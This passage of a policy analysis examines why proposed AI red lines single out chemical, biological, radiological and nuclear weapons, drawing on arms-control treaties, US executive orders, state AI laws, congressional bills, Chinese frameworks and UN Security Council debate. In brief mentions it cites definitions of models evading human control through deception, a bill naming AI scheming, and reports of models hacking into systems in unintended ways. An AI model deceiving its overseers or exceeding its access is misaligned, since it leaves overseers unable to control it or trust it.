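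### Whether the treaties are enough for AI

Legal writers disagree about how well the treaties fit this problem. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) argues that the BWC can handle AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories, and language models that make weapons easier to build, because all of these threats involve biological agents and the treaty applies whenever someone intends to use such agents for harm. It concedes that intent is hard to prove and that states may disagree about it.

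*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues more broadly that AI systems themselves "fit squarely" within weapons law because that law depends on a weapon's effects rather than its physical form. The argument relies on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, so it is more convincing for software that an army uses to attack people than for a commercial chatbot that gives a civilian bad advice.

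Other writers see a gap in the rules. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), an entry in a competition for young biosecurity specialists, warns of an "accountability vacuum" and proposes widening the BWC's definition to include cyber-biological threats and harm to infrastructure. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* accepts that the CWC covers weapons work done with AI, but points out that people can design molecules on a computer without the declarations and inspections that apply to chemical plants. In a set of slides, the arms-control researcher Gunnar Jeremias found very few specific legal norms on AI at any level.

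Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate the ban on the weapons from the duties of AI developers. The treaties clearly forbid the weapons, however people design them, but contain almost nothing about what an AI developer must test or when it must stop. The ban may be enough for the treaty-precedent explanation, because a drafter who cites the conventions doesn't have to persuade anyone that the outcome is unacceptable and can go straight to the developer's duties.

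### A norm without inspectors

The BWC would be a poor model for drafters seeking enforcement, because it has no permanent inspectorate. The CWC has one, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. BWC members can consult one another or complain to the Security Council, and the Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that the UN has a separate mechanism for alleged use.

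Without inspectors, violations of the BWC are hard to detect. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Negotiations on a verification protocol broke down in 2001 when the United States blocked it. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States rejected one verification method because it was concerned about companies' proprietary information. AI developers could easily raise the same objection.

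The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member states. According to the Lieber Institute article, the number of suspected state programmes has fallen since the 1960s, and no state has used biological weapons since then. The treaty is not the only cause, because the decline began before it existed and the United States had already renounced the weapons on its own. But a government that breaks the ban risks its reputation, and Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to obey an AI agreement that nobody can enforce.

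In a collection from NTI, biosecurity specialists Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane also propose ways to strengthen the ban without an inspectorate: making states' activities more transparent, getting better at tracing attacks to their source, and holding those responsible to account. All three would make the weapons less attractive to a government weighing risks and benefits. They would probably do less to deter a private person who expects to die in the attack.

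The norm against biological and chemical weapons is useful to people who write AI red lines. Almost no government openly defends these weapons, so a company or campaign that names them is unlikely to start an argument about whether they should be legal. OPCW inspections matter less here because nobody expects them to cover chatbot answers.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal to limit compute, uses the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for inspecting computing facilities, not for a red line on weapons assistance. It takes the OPCW, which carries out the treaty's inspections, as a model because the chemicals and equipment the OPCW monitors also have legitimate uses, as AI chips do.

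Company frameworks cover chemical weapons slightly less often than biological ones, and the scientists in London left chemical weapons out altogether, even though the chemical weapons treaty is stronger. We would not expect this if stronger law led to more red lines. Perhaps drafters see less need for an AI red line where a treaty already provides for inspections, in which case they are filling a gap in the law rather than following its example.

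### What the treaty bodies have done about AI

An OPCW working group warned in a March 2026 report on AI (OPCW, 2026) that tools which speed up legitimate research could also help people design harmful chemicals faster or with less expertise. The group recommended keeping a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and informing those companies of the risks. It also recommended a list of warning signs, such as unusual patterns of queries, to help national authorities recognise misuse.

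The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite this report as the start of a list of misuse risks that could form the basis of red lines. That reading is generous, because the working group suggested signs that someone might be misusing AI but did not propose to prohibit any model or capability. Much of the report covers how the OPCW could use AI itself, for example to process declarations and train inspectors.

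The OPCW has reason to be interested in private misuse. Its executive council adopted a decision on chemical weapons and non-state actors in 2017, which an OPCW (2026) note on counter-terrorism still cites. AI companies and governments could therefore take the problem to the OPCW, which has relevant expertise.

BWC members are moving more slowly. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists scientific developments, national laws, compliance and verification as part of its mandate. The group held its ninth session in August 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026). Alongside that session, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), helped host discussions on a lasting body for scientific advice.

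De Vries thought the working group was unlikely to agree on recommendations before the 2027 review conference, especially because of Russian obstruction. De Vries also considered AI-assisted verification, which President Trump had raised at the UN, out of reach. In November 2026, Khotcholava was still arguing in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks.

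The OPCW's report came two years after the Beijing statement, so it can't have been the source of the red line on weapons. If the treaties influenced the scientists, they did so through their text and reputation.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for the treaty explanation. In the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the recognised nuclear powers promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to make nuclear weapons, and the BWC's negotiators later used almost the same words. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which was the model for the OPCW, also inspects for compliance with the nuclear treaty. Finke suggests that states accepted these intrusive inspections because they were so afraid of nuclear war.

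Only about half as many company frameworks cover help with nuclear weapons as cover help with biological weapons, and the Seoul ministers left nuclear weapons out. If legal precedent determined what red-line proposals name, the two should appear about equally often.

The explanation could still hold if drafters borrow only from complete bans, since the NPT exempts five nuclear powers. That would fit the Beijing statement, which covers all weapons of mass destruction but cites only the biological and chemical conventions. The explanation works less well for companies, whose main concern is misuse by private people. The NPT gives no private person the right to a nuclear weapon, and Resolution 1540 treats nuclear, chemical and biological weapons alike, so a company that covers only biology is drawing a distinction that isn't in the law on non-state actors.

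AI red lines also cover nuclear weapons, but often for a different reason. A collection of papers from SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, mainly discusses misuse when it covers chemical and biological weapons, and AI in command and control when it covers nuclear weapons. The Global Call's examples make the same distinction, with a separate line against letting AI launch nuclear weapons. That line is based on the agreement between the American and Chinese presidents, which is a political statement, not a treaty.

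The European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* argues that limits on AI can build on universal norms but must fit the separate rules for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Drafters who write "CBRN" or "weapons of mass destruction" ignore those differences. They would more likely have written a separate red line for each type of weapon if they had started from the treaties.

### Loss of control

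No treaty forbids building an AI system that people can't shut down. Yet in the ten documents compared earlier, loss of control appears slightly more often than weapons assistance, and it more often triggers a duty. Cyberattacks also trigger a duty more often than weapons assistance does, though they have no dedicated treaty either.

A danger can therefore appear on these lists without a treaty. Nuclear weapons show that a treaty doesn't guarantee a place, as do landmines, which have a treaty but no red line on any of the lists described so far. A treaty may still make a danger more likely to be listed. Company frameworks cover biological weapons more often than loss of control, but companies can also test for weapons assistance more easily, so the treaty may not be the reason.

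The Global Call's organisers cite other precedents for dangers that no treaty covers. For self-replication, they cite the scientists' consensus from Beijing. For systems that nobody can switch off, they cite the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 document backed by experts and civil society groups. Since they could find some authority for almost any danger they wanted to include, citing the weapons conventions doesn't show that they chose weapons because of the conventions.

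## How governments' existing CBRN work took in AI

Governments need officials to carry out weapons treaties, and many already had officials working on CBRN threats before chatbots appeared. A minister who worried about AI and weapons could therefore give the problem to an existing office. In the United States and Britain, this probably helped keep weapons on the list of proposed red lines more than it explains why they were first included.

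### Where the category came from

The grouping began as a way to divide work between committees. In 1948, a United Nations commission on conventional arms listed the weapons it would leave to others: atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. Officials now abbreviate the four existing kinds to CBRN.

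National governments built laws and offices around the category. In 1994, the US Congress made it a federal crime to use a weapon of mass destruction, and defined the term so broadly that it includes ordinary bombs. In 2018, Congress set up a Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office in the Department of Homeland Security. By then, the armed forces and the nuclear laboratories had employed specialists with security clearances for decades.

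### How AI entered the American documents

In July 2023, several AI companies voluntarily committed to President Biden that they would test powerful new models for dangerous abilities, known as red-teaming, and publish the results. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists five subjects for the tests. The first is "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks", and the others are cyberattacks, the use of tools, self-replication and societal risks such as bias.

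Weapons therefore came first on an official list three months before the scientists met in Oxford and eight months before they wrote their red lines in Beijing. But the government's CBRN offices don't seem to have started the concern either. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its safety report described testing whether the model could help people seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI had thus covered all four kinds of weapon in the government's category before the White House named three of them, though it may well have borrowed the category from those offices.

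In October 2023, Biden wrote the category into Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. It gave three examples of such tasks:

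- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so the definition concerned capability rather than behaviour. Companies developing such models had to report their training plans, security and red-team results to the government. If Larkfield, the invented company, had found that its new model could help novices make a weapon, it would have had to report the finding, but the order would not have stopped the release.

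Larkfield had to report whether or not it found a danger. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order's threshold for models that could aid cyberattacks was no lower than the general one.

In his executive order on AI, Biden gave much of the follow-up work to departments that already dealt with CBRN weapons. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether AI could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, using existing solutions where possible. Homeland Security was to study how people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons. The order had no comparable section on AI evading human control, although companies had to report any tests for self-replication.

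### The Homeland Security report

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the Homeland Security study, which became public in June 2024. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the office found that AI companies had uneven access to expertise on chemical and biological threats. Its head, Mary Ellen Callahan, said the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

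The office had expertise in CBRN threats and proposed training AI testers on them, including on particular high-risk materials, if the testers passed background checks or obtained security clearances. It also wanted AI added to existing national plans for biological defence. A government would find it much harder to offer similar training on self-replicating AI, because it has no group of experienced officials to teach it.

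The office came close to recommending a red line when it suggested government standards for testing language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses", though FedScoop thought it unclear what this would involve. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) notes that none of the recommendations was enforceable. The department planned to pursue them through existing coordination groups and to include AI in threat assessments it already carried out.

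In October 2024, Biden divided the testing of AI models between a new office and an old one, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. The US AI Safety Institute, founded the year before, would test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or act maliciously on their own. The Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks through the agency that looks after the US nuclear stockpile.

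This may explain why nuclear weapons are missing from some later American lists. An institute doing unclassified work had little reason to list a danger that another agency handled. It might also help explain why fewer company frameworks cover nuclear weapons than biological ones, since a company can't easily test for knowledge the government keeps secret.

### What survived the change of administration

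President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Five months later, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he also told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden had assigned the institute all three in October 2024, along with models that act maliciously on their own, which Lutnick did not mention. In January 2026, a briefing paper from the House Science Committee (2026) still listed the same three.

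Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again combined hostility to Biden's order with concern about weapons. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan told officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risk. It also warned that frontier models might help with cyberattacks and with CBRNE weapons (the E stands for explosives). CAISI and agencies with relevant expertise were to evaluate models for these dangers.

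On biology, the plan was tougher than Biden's order in one respect. Both required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen orders. Biden had suggested that researchers could attest that they complied, but Trump's officials wanted a way to enforce the rule. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* traces the funding requirement to Biden's revoked order through a later order that Trump signed before the plan.

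Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In his speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's scientists were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control. He said they were "not looking into freedom of speech" or deciding what counts as bias. The government's press release also put chemical and biological weapons first.

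Kyle told UK Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". This was only partly true of the institute's stated purpose, which in 2023, according to eWeek, was to explore everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The old name covered bias as well as weapons and cyberattacks, but the new name did not cover bias.

The offices probably contributed to this continuity, because their officials could carry on with the same work under a new government. But they can't be the whole explanation, since American agencies also had experience dealing with discrimination, and that didn't keep bias on the list. Weapons also had an advantage because nobody could confuse testing AI models for weapons risks with censorship.

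Loss of control got less attention in the United States than in Britain. The Action Plan's section on national security risks does not mention models that evade human control, which had been one of Biden's three examples. The plan funds research on keeping AI under control, but mainly so that the armed forces and others can rely on it.

Governments also have offices that handle cyberattacks, and those offices have recently gained a larger role in AI. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which creates a category of "covered frontier models". Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong in it, after consulting the national cyber director and the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, among others. Developers can then choose to give the government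 access to those models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the arrangement as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. Existing offices may therefore help explain why governments took up weapons as an AI risk more readily than loss of control, but not why weapons would rank above cyberattacks.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

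According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment under the accord, including risks involving "cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats". These are CAISI's three subjects, in the same order, so the drafters very likely took them from existing policy. The companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, a problem three of the six had recently reported.

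Under the other provisions, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are supposed to check the controls and make sure the company fixes any problems they find. Mascellino reports no duty to stop training or withhold a model. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, kept much of Biden's list after Trump had rescinded the order. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things, the first of which is giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The others are carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human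 oversight, and evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, which makes it similar to the idea of uplift. Its threshold is measured in deaths and dollars, which is consistent with the dangers being chosen for their scale. But the threshold is the same for all three dangers, so scale doesn't explain why weapons come first.

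California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to halt anything, but it could make a company's own promise enforceable. If Larkfield were large enough to fall under the law and its framework said it would not release a model that helps novices make weapons, California could fine it for releasing one anyway. But Larkfield could rewrite the framework first, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

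New York's legislators came closer to requiring a halt by law. The version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, resulting from a CBRN weapon or from a model committing certain crimes with little human involvement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban on release and brought the act close to California's law. California's legislature had passed a similar ban in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it.

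Illinois enacted a comparable law, SB 315, in July 2026. It mainly adds a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can find that a company has broken its own rules on weapons, but the legislature has not decided when a company must stop.

The CBRN entry in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers accidents as well as attacks, and applies when a model makes CBRN weapons significantly easier to obtain or significantly more harmful. Developers who sign the code agree not to proceed while the risk from CBRN, or from any of the other three dangers it lists, is unacceptable. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

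| Document | Weapons covered | Main duty | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House company commitments (2023) | Biological, chemical, radiological | Test models and publish results | No |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded) | All four | Report to the government | No |
| CAISI's instructions (2025) | Biological, chemical | Government tests, by agreement | No |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | All four, plus explosives | Government tests, with developers | No |
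| California's SB 53 (2025) | All four | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents | Only if the company's own framework has one |
| EU code of practice (2025) | All four | Assess and reduce risks | Yes, while a risk is unacceptable |
| White House Accord (2026) | Biological, chemical | Monitor models and audit the controls | None reported |

Governments have often named these weapons, but they have mostly asked for tests and paperwork. Even under the EU code, each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable.

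### The criticism that CBRN hides military AI

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a "fixation on hypothetical CBRN weapons" has drawn attention away from what armed forces already do with AI. Their main concern is its use for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. They point to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that they say contributed to a large number of civilian deaths in Gaza. They treat these systems as a warning, even though none is a general-purpose model, because companies and officials have proposed similar uses for commercial models.

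Khlaaf and colleagues think that fear of CBRN weapons led policymakers to rely on compute thresholds and limits on releasing model weights. They consider both measures ineffective, since developers can match a large model's abilities with less compute, and attackers can extract data from a model without having its weights. Neither measure deals with the personal information in training data, which Khlaaf and colleagues say could help a military identify and track people. They want developers to remove that information, and they suggest that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models.

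The best reply is that Biden dealt with military AI separately. Executive Order 14110 called for a memorandum on military and intelligence uses, and Biden issued that memorandum in the same month that Khlaaf and colleagues published their paper. The White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says it fulfils that instruction. Governments also have ordinary legal reasons to keep the subjects apart. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts military systems because national security remains the responsibility of member states.

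The paper probably also overstates how much CBRN concerns led to compute thresholds. The treaty drafts that rely most on these thresholds come from people who fear superintelligence, and the drafts' articles hardly mention weapons. The lower threshold in Biden's executive order for models trained mainly on biological data is better evidence for the paper's claim.

But a separate memorandum doesn't fully answer the criticism. Biden's order called for guidance on managing risks to people's rights and safety, and on the "continued adoption" of AI for national security. Khlaaf and colleagues wanted outside limits on military AI, whereas the memorandum left the government to supervise its own use. California's definition of catastrophic risk similarly excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A red line against AI targeting would restrict a defence ministry far more than one against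 helping terrorists, and that probably had some influence on which one governments wrote down.

It is harder to show that attention to one subject reduces attention to the other. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* list mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons as examples alongside weapons of mass destruction. The Asilomar conference principles set out by Berke and colleagues cover surveillance systems and nuclear command as well as biological security. Campaigners and researchers can evidently discuss both subjects. The separation is clearest in government documents.

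### Which weapons the acronym brings with it

Several of the documents that use the full acronym focus mainly on biology. The CBRN section of Biden's order had "a particular focus on biological weapons", and the study it commissioned from the National Academies was about biosecurity alone. Until there was official guidance on testing, companies had to report test results for biological weapons but not for chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. Axios' *DHS* (2024) covered the Homeland Security report on all four kinds of weapon as a biosecurity story.

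Radiological weapons seem to be included mostly because they are part of the acronym CBRN. They appear in definitions that cover all four categories, but officials usually leave them out of shorter lists, as they did at CAISI and the British institute. The 2023 company commitments are an exception, since they include radiological risks but not nuclear ones.

The attention to chemical weapons depends much less on the acronym CBRN. The Seoul ministers, the British government, CAISI and the White House Accord all named chemical dangers without using it. The reason may be the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, or the expertise that the two threats have in common. Company frameworks also cover chemical weapons more often than radiological or nuclear ones.

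A broad category is also harder to test. Hopkins, who works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, urged CAISI to concentrate on biological threats that could cause a pandemic. She warned that dozens of expensive tests for every kind of biological misuse would be hard to sustain and could draw attention to less serious dangers. Her advice covered only biology, and giving chemical, radiological and nuclear threats equal attention would require even more tests.

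## Whether the US parties, and the US and China, agree on it

The US government still treated help with biological and chemical weapons as an AI danger after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, but it dropped bias and misinformation. Rival politicians can evidently agree about these weapons. But if agreement explains why so many red-line proposals name them, Republicans and Democrats, and the US and China, should have supported this red line more firmly than others since before it became common.

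Democrats and Republicans in Congress agreed early that AI help with biological and chemical weapons is a danger, but they agree at least as firmly on some other AI dangers. The United States and China each name the danger in official documents, but the joint understandings between their presidents have been about human control over the use of force.

### Bills in Congress

In July 2023, three months before scientists first met in Oxford, Senators Ed Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act. The bill would have required the health department to assess whether AI could help someone develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons. Later that month, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned about AI-assisted biological attacks before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Democrat Richard Blumenthal, with Josh Hawley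 as its senior Republican.

In April 2024, a month after the Beijing statement, four US senators proposed a framework for extreme AI risks. They were Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats. The framework covered only AI help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks.

Their rules would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either broadly capable or meant for fields such as bioengineering. If Larkfield, the invented company, had built such a model, it would have needed a licence to release it, and could not have got one without showing adequate safeguards against those four dangers. The senators, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill in December 2024. Romney left the Senate about two weeks later, and the bill lapsed when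 that Congress ended.

In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which addresses a wider range of dangers. It would require developers to put models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations through an Energy Department testing programme, and would fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without doing so. The senators list weaponisation by foreign adversaries or terrorists alongside loss of control, scheming by AI systems, threats to critical infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties and jobs. The bill doesn't single out biology or chemistry.

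The 2026 proposals have less in common. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a biosecurity bill that puts the duty on suppliers of synthetic DNA, who would have to screen their orders, rather than on AI developers. Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposed ban on superintelligence doesn't mention help with weapons. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

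| Proposal | Who proposed it | Role of weapons | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (2023) | One Republican, one Democrat | The whole subject | No |
| Framework for extreme risks (2024) | Two Republicans, one Democrat, one independent | Three of the four dangers | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | One Republican, one Democrat | One of several dangers | Yes, if the developer skips the tests |
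| Cotton and Klobuchar's biosecurity bill (2026) | One Republican, one Democrat | Biology only | No, it covers DNA suppliers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | One independent, one Democrat | Absent from the sponsors' summary | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | A company | Probably part of "catastrophic risk" | Only through a court |

The four proposals with backers from both parties all deal with weapons or biology, while the bill that no Republican introduced is about losing control of AI. This is roughly what the common-ground explanation predicts. But the sample is small, and because all six proposals are about severe risks, we can't use them to compare weapons with more ordinary dangers.

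Congress has gone further on some of those. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Cruz, a Republican, and Klobuchar led it in the Senate, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. Congress also stated in its annual defence act of December 2024 that AI should not undermine the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action. It has not turned any of the weapons triggers into law.

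Members of Congress probably agree that AI shouldn't help terrorists. They disagree about licences, federal power over companies and the race with China, and a bill raises all three issues once it attaches a legal duty to an AI's ability to help with weapons. A criminal ban on publishing fake nude images doesn't raise any of them. The parties' agreement on weapons therefore makes it easy to name the danger in a bill but does little to help the bill pass.

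### Trump's plan to verify the weapons ban

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and would pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust.

This was a notable change, because the United States had blocked a verification protocol for the same treaty in 2001. But the proposal would use AI to catch people who make biological weapons, and it would not limit AI itself. A company could sell a model that helped novices with pathogens and still comply with everything Trump asked for. The proposal would presumably target mainly governments, since they are the treaty's members, whereas most AI red lines on weapons are about private people.

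The speech shows that a Republican president who dislikes AI regulation was comfortable condemning biological weapons to an international audience. No one in either party is likely to attack a president for that.

### What Chinese documents contain

Chinese scientists have signed every IDAIS statement and the Chinese company Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but China's government did not sign the ministers' paragraph on weapons. However, the government's own AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, warns that developers could lose control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Extremists or terrorists might then use AI to learn how to design, make and use such weapons, which would undermine existing controls.

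The first version of the framework, from September 2024, has a passage on how AI could make it easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire and use these weapons. Biden's executive order, published eleven months earlier, has the same verbs in the same order. The Chinese drafters very likely consulted the American text. If so, the Chinese government's agreement came partly from copying a line that was already common, so it can't explain how the line became common.

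The reference to missiles, however, reflects China's own practice. Its export-control rules have long grouped missiles with nuclear, biological and chemical items, much as American officials group radiological weapons with the other three. The drafters seem to have taken a concern from abroad and fitted it into a domestic category, which is better evidence for the existing-offices explanation than for agreement between the US and China.

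The framework is guidance, and it lists weapons among many risks, including loss of control. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, mostly cover personal data, discrimination and the content that systems produce. Official Chinese texts therefore list help with weapons as a hazard, but not as a trigger for action.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025, lists biological and chemical threats among the dangers that can trigger restrictions on a model, along with cyberattacks, mass persuasion, self-replication and others. It sorts risks into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may deploy a model normally in the green zone, need stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses it in the yellow zone, and should suspend development, deployment or both in the red zone. When the laboratory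 tested recent models, it found none in the red zone, but it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

A state-backed Chinese laboratory has published a conditional halt that covers help with weapons. This is not government policy, since the laboratory wrote it with a private organisation and no law requires Chinese companies to follow it.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared American and Chinese documents and highlighted overlaps on the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of systems. Nobody has proposed a red line on either subject, so agreement between the two countries evidently isn't enough to produce one.

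### Unofficial talks on AI and biology

Private experts from the US and China have gone into more detail than their governments. INHR, an organisation based in Geneva and the United States, runs a dialogue on military AI with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The participants include retired generals, diplomats and business people from 13 countries, among them China, Russia and India. In May 2024 they set up a working group on AI and biology.

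INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of that group. Fourteen organisations endorsed it, including the biosecurity centres at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and St Petersburg State University. They agreed it was "especially imperative" to stop AI from causing widespread harm, for example by making biological weapons much easier to design, acquire and use.

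Their 20 recommendations are milder than that phrase. INHR and its partners want governments to develop tests for dangerous biological capabilities, starting with those that could cause harm on a global scale, and to make the tests routine. They also want governments to require or encourage DNA suppliers to screen orders, consider a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention, and name an official contact point for other governments. If a test finds a dangerous capability, they want governments to "actively consider appropriate consequences". They do not propose halting anything, and the term "red line" doesn't appear.

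Chemical weapons barely come up either. The heading of the last group of recommendations refers to "chem-bio threats", but the recommendations under it are about biology.

This is good evidence that American and Chinese specialists can agree on the danger and on some practical steps, but weaker evidence that their governments can. Members of the working group took part as individuals, the recommendations do not necessarily reflect all their views, and the Washington think tank that co-hosts the dialogue has a policy of not endorsing documents. Some of the Chinese evidence also comes from one small organisation with close ties to the international AI safety community, Concordia AI, which helped to write the Shanghai framework and endorsed these recommendations, and whose chief executive signed an IDAIS statement.

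### Nuclear launch, and a proposal to the Security Council

The first AI limit that an American and a Chinese president agreed on was about nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. They were concerned about a machine starting a war between states, and they made no similar statement about AI that helps terrorists.

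Each president could accept the understanding on nuclear weapons because neither wanted to give a computer control of his arsenal, and it required no inspections, tests or changes by any company. The two governments could just as easily affirm, in principle, a red line against AI help with biological and chemical weapons. But it would have little effect unless someone checked commercial models, and the most capable ones belong to companies that both governments regard as national assets.

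Amodei proposed such a line to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, exactly a year after Trump's speech. France convened the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports that Amodei described two main risks, misuse and models that their developers can't control, and suggested that countries begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

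This is a clear example of the common-ground explanation. Amodei had told the Council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, but he suggested starting with an agreement on bioweapons, apparently because he thought states could accept it soonest. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he also asked governments to work out how to verify what models can do and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse.

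The two reports describe the ban differently. Stanciuc's version would forbid people to use AI to make biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention and the national laws under it already cover. Borenstein and Peltz's version would have countries agree not to let AI build such weapons, which sounds more like a duty to control the systems. Only the second would add much to existing law. Governments may find a narrow ban easy to accept partly because they can read it as a promise they have already made.

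France cited the risk of weapons when it brought AI to the UN Security Council. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University, summarises the French argument that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. That would make AI a matter for a body responsible for international peace and security. The Council had already adopted Resolution 1540, which covers biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control would have been harder to justify on precedent alone, although France put that on the agenda too.

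The White House official Michael Kratsios told the Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". The Center on International Cooperation quotes his further warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

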